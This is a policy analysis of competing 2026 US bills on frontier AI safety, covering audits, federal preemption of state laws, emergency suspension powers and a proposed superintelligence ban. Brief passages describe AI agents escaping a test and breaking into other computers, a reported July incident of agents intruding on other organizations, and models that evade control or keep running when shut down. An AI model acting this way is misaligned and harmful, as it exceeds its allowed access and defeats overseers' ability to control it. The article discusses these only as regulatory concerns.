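On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

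The draft's safety rules borrowed heavily from the laws in California, New York and Illinois, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire a federally licensed auditor every six months. The auditor would check whether the company had complied with the law and its own framework, as Illinois's auditors do, but would also judge whether the framework was good enough. In exchange, states could not regulate the development of AI models for three years. The audit and disclosure rules would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

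Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, objected to its limits on states. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the leaders of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Safety groups disagreed about the bill. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called the override of state laws a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads in Massachusetts aimed at Trahan. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill for having sponsors from both parties, according to ArcaMax.

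Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven of these bills had cleared committee by September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on July 23. Obernolte's office described the act as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

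According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act covers companies mainly by how much they spend on AI. The June draft applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The new bill would require a frontier developer to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuous assessment by a licensed organization. The change would extend coverage to a well-funded start-up that had few customers but was training very powerful models.

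The FRONTIER Act also replaced the three-year freeze on state laws with a narrower rule about disclosure, audits and incident reports. The act's summary contains no such time limit, so this rule would apparently be permanent. The rule and the freeze are easy to confuse. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed a three-year freeze to the Obernolte-Trahan bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, was still objecting to one in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

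### The rival drafts

Three senators worked on a separate bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were close to a deal, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly, and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power.

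In September, aides and a lobbyist described the draft to Reuters. It would put a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had published a text. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". Two Republican leaders were considering this duty of care, which California, New York and Illinois had all left out of their final laws.

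Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, was not part of the talks and published her own framework on October 7. Under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for models capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check each one before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also proposed legal accountability for foreseeable harms (IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China*).

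On October 16 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers its own bill, the AEGIS Act (summarized by Reuters in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Anthropic said the bill was a legal version of proposals it had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June, but it would not say how widely it had shared the bill (The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*).

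| Proposal | Who sets the standards | Who checks the developer | Who can stop a model, and on what evidence | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | Developers write their own frameworks | Licensed auditors, every six months | Auditors must refer imminent catastrophic risks to the attorney general | No state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers write frameworks that meet federal minimums | Yearly auditors, plus continuous assessment of the largest developers | The commerce secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | No state rules on safety disclosure, audits or incident reports; Trahan's November outline would allow stricter ones |
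| Senate negotiators, September | Developers owe a duty of care; Commerce can demand proof | Government auditors | The government, if it judges a model unsafe; the courts' role is undecided | No enforcement of state laws on certain risks |
| Cantwell, October | NIST | Government and independent experts | Developers need an independent audit before release | Not addressed |
| AEGIS Act, October | Developers test their models and publish the findings | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, for an imminent risk above a set size | Overrides some laws, including California's |

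### What the safety groups asked for

The letter that ARI and 19 other organizations sent to the Senate on September 16, while Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, made three minimum demands:

- The government, not AI companies, must set binding and enforceable safety standards.
- Audits must be mandatory and independent.
- States must remain free to go beyond the federal rules.

The signers treated other measures, such as whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots, as worthwhile but not part of the minimum. They did not ask for a power to stop models, but they wrote that the most advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, which usually campaign about more ordinary harms, therefore signed a warning about extinction. Alex Bores signed as an individual, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine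 Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned about AI destroying humanity.

Cantwell's plan comes closest to meeting the demand for government standards. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, welcomed her choice of NIST because the agency usually writes voluntary guidance that companies are eager to follow (Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). But IANS describes her standards as enforceable, so either NIST would have to start acting as a regulator or another agency would have to enforce them.

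The FRONTIER Act meets the demand only partly. Companies would still write their own frameworks, but a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for them. Those requirements could be strict or demand very little, depending on the under secretary. A licensed organization would also assess whether each of the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This goes further than the Illinois audits, but a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use this test to justify a great deal of risk. The official summary says that developers must undergo the assessment, but it doesn't list a requirement to pass.

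The proposals differ on who would pay the auditors. Under the AEGIS Act, a developer could pay its evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on their findings, though an evaluator might still be lenient to keep its client. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also hire their assessors, and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, would report every year on how independent those assessors were.

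The Senate negotiators were considering government auditors, who would not depend on a client but would need staff who understood the models. The June draft would have given the Commerce Department's AI testing center $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A company must spend about 30 times that amount over the same period to reach the FRONTIER Act's top tier.

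### Who could stop a model

In June, the government had already used export controls, which limit what Americans may supply to foreigners, to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no way to limit Fable 5 to American citizens. The company cooperated instead of going to court, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after nearly three weeks.

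The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary judgment and would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. A Republican congressman proposed this emergency power in 2026, two years after critics attacked the Center for AI Policy's model bill over a similar one.

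Under the AEGIS Act, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. The outside evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then go to court. No other part of the government could suspend a model.

Anthropic had good reason to want these limits, since the Pentagon had banned it in February and the export order had followed in June. The public also has some reason to want them, because a president could use safety as an excuse to punish a company he disliked. However, the limits would slow the government's response. Federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so, but they would be ruling on technical evidence of a kind that few courts have seen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the decision afterward.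 The Senate negotiators had not agreed on how to involve the courts.

A third approach would require companies to build in a "kill switch". A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted companies to control the switch. He told Everett and Gold that anything more ambitious would be impossible before the election (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

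### Reporting a danger and stopping a model

Under the AEGIS Act, a judge could suspend a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Encode criticized the threshold, and Anthropic answered that it came from California law.

Anthropic was right that the figures came from SB 53, which Encode had sponsored. But California uses them to decide which risks a company must plan for and disclose, and SB 53 does not let the state stop a model. The same figures may be wrong for that purpose. Companies file some unnecessary reports if a reporting threshold is too low. But if a threshold for stopping a model is too low, officials can shut down a useful product over a minor danger, and if it is too high, they have to wait until a disaster is close.

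Reporting an incident and stopping a model also require different evidence. A company can report something that has already happened, such as the theft of a model's weights, but to stop a model, the government has to show what the model is likely to do. The FRONTIER Act sets separate conditions for each. It lists four kinds of incident that developers must report, and a forum post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, points out that three of them don't require any harm to have occurred. The bill allows emergency orders only when there is a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, almost the same threshold as in the AEGIS Act.

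Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into another company's computers and does $5 million in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report that it had lost control of the model. The commerce secretary could suspend the model only after finding that it now threatened a much larger disaster. The escape would be good evidence of that threat, since an agent that can break into one company may be able to break into a hospital or a power grid, but the developer could reply that it had fixed the fault.

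Neither bill, as its backers have described it, sets a minimum probability. If testers found a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model would help someone kill 100,000 people within a year, the expected number of deaths would be 100, twice the threshold. But a judge might well decide that such an unlikely disaster was not "imminent". For rare but enormous disasters, that word could therefore matter more than the number of deaths.

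Anthropic also appears to have borrowed only part of California's definition. Politico's account of the AEGIS Act mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' control. SB 53 also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the bill as Politico describes it, a model that helped someone make a nerve agent might be outside the judge's authority.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the AEGIS Act "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had done more than other frontier companies, but he considered the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The two bills set nearly the same thresholds, but the FRONTIER Act gives the government more power because the secretary can act without first going to court.

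### What would happen to state laws

Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The AEGIS Act would override some state laws, including California's. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement only if the Act is strong enough to replace those laws.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the official summary names existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The federal rules would be tougher than SB 53 in several respects. A developer that broke them could owe $1 million per violation per day, instead of $1 million per violation, and would face yearly audits, which SB 53 does not require. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. States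 would lose the chance to go further in the three areas, even if the Commerce Department wrote weak minimum requirements. Laws on children's chatbots would survive, as would ordinary negligence law.

On November 19 Trahan released an outline of a new version that made the federal rules a minimum standard. The bill would override only state laws that protected people less than it did, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose their use of AI to build new models with little human involvement, and submit to audits of that use. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

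The revision would satisfy the safety groups' demand on state law, but it would remove what the industry most wanted from a federal bill. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said companies wanted a "harmonized national approach". His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out, however, that most of this sum is extra tax revenue that the group assumes faster adoption of AI would bring.

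A federal floor also needs a rule for comparing laws. If a state required incident reports sooner than Congress did but imposed smaller fines, a court would have to decide whether the state law was "more protective". If the court compared the laws clause by clause, a developer could end up with the state's deadline and the federal fine. That would protect the public well but would not give the industry the single set of rules it wants.

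### The administration's voluntary approach

The Trump administration opposed safety laws even when Republicans wrote them. In February it told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which resembled SB 53, and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

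In September President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also said the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told reporters that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would cost the United States its lead over China. A moratorium was the most extreme proposal, and neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Senate draft would impose one.

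On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it relied largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, though it left room for regulation later. An accord can take effect much sooner than a law, and this one included companies that might have fought a law. But a company can ignore a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. The groups that wrote to the Senate two weeks earlier had complained that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

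The administration was willing to intervene, and its June export order restricted a frontier model more than any American safety law had. It relied on voluntary promises and existing powers, which let it decide case by case when to step in, without having to meet a standard set by Congress for dangerous models.

### What the election changed

In November Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and Cantwell is in line to replace him. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will have to introduce it again.

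The results made Congress much less likely to override state AI laws, according to the National Law Review. They did less to improve the chances of a federal safety law, because most bills will still need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. If Trump vetoes a bill and every member votes, Democrats will need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and some want a federal charter for AI companies, similar to a bank charter.

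November's exit poll on AI and data centers gave Democrats a reason to act. But voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many voters may therefore have been thinking about electricity bills, which the FRONTIER Act would not affect. An October survey cited by the National Law Review is clearer evidence of support for regulating AI, since 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

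Democrats will be able to hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. Their House committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, compared with 72 hours in New York. The request is not legally binding, but a company that refuses may have to explain why at a hearing.

In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its members plan to help write bills and, when an AI system malfunctions, to investigate quickly and brief Congress. The caucus could help find Republican votes, though it cannot pass a bill or compel testimony. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January with a plan for independently verified safety standards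 and fines for companies that violate them.

### Audits or a halt

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, wants to stop AI development rather than just supervise it. In September he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes abilities such as speeding up AI research, entering secured systems without permission, and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down.

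The ban's scope would depend on the definition. If any one of those abilities were enough, the ban would apply to models that already exist, since companies use AI to speed up their research and OpenAI's agents broke into other organizations' computers in July. If a model had to have all of them, a company could still build a very dangerous model that lacked one. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who supports the ban, plans a narrower bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until Congress put other safeguards in place.

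Phil Aroneanu, the director of Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, told the Associated Press that Congress moves slowly and that a pause would give it time to write good legislation. He expected support for unrestricted development to collapse suddenly. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for every frontier developer, also thought the danger was growing, because more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand. But she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because the states had acted.

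Auditors can help only if they can still recognize a dangerous model. If Purser is right that this is getting harder, audits will become less reliable as models improve, which is a reason to stop sooner. But a halt would need a clear limit on what companies may train, a way to detect cheating at home and abroad, and some test for when development could resume. Someone would have to run that test, so even Irreplaceable's plan would probably need the auditors Purser wants.

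The two camps can still work together. At an event in Washington in September, Trahan appeared on the same program as Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and said her bill should "just be the start". The halt campaign might make her proposed audits look moderate to nervous Republicans. But it also lets opponents such as Johnson argue against a moratorium, which is easier to attack, without mentioning the audits.
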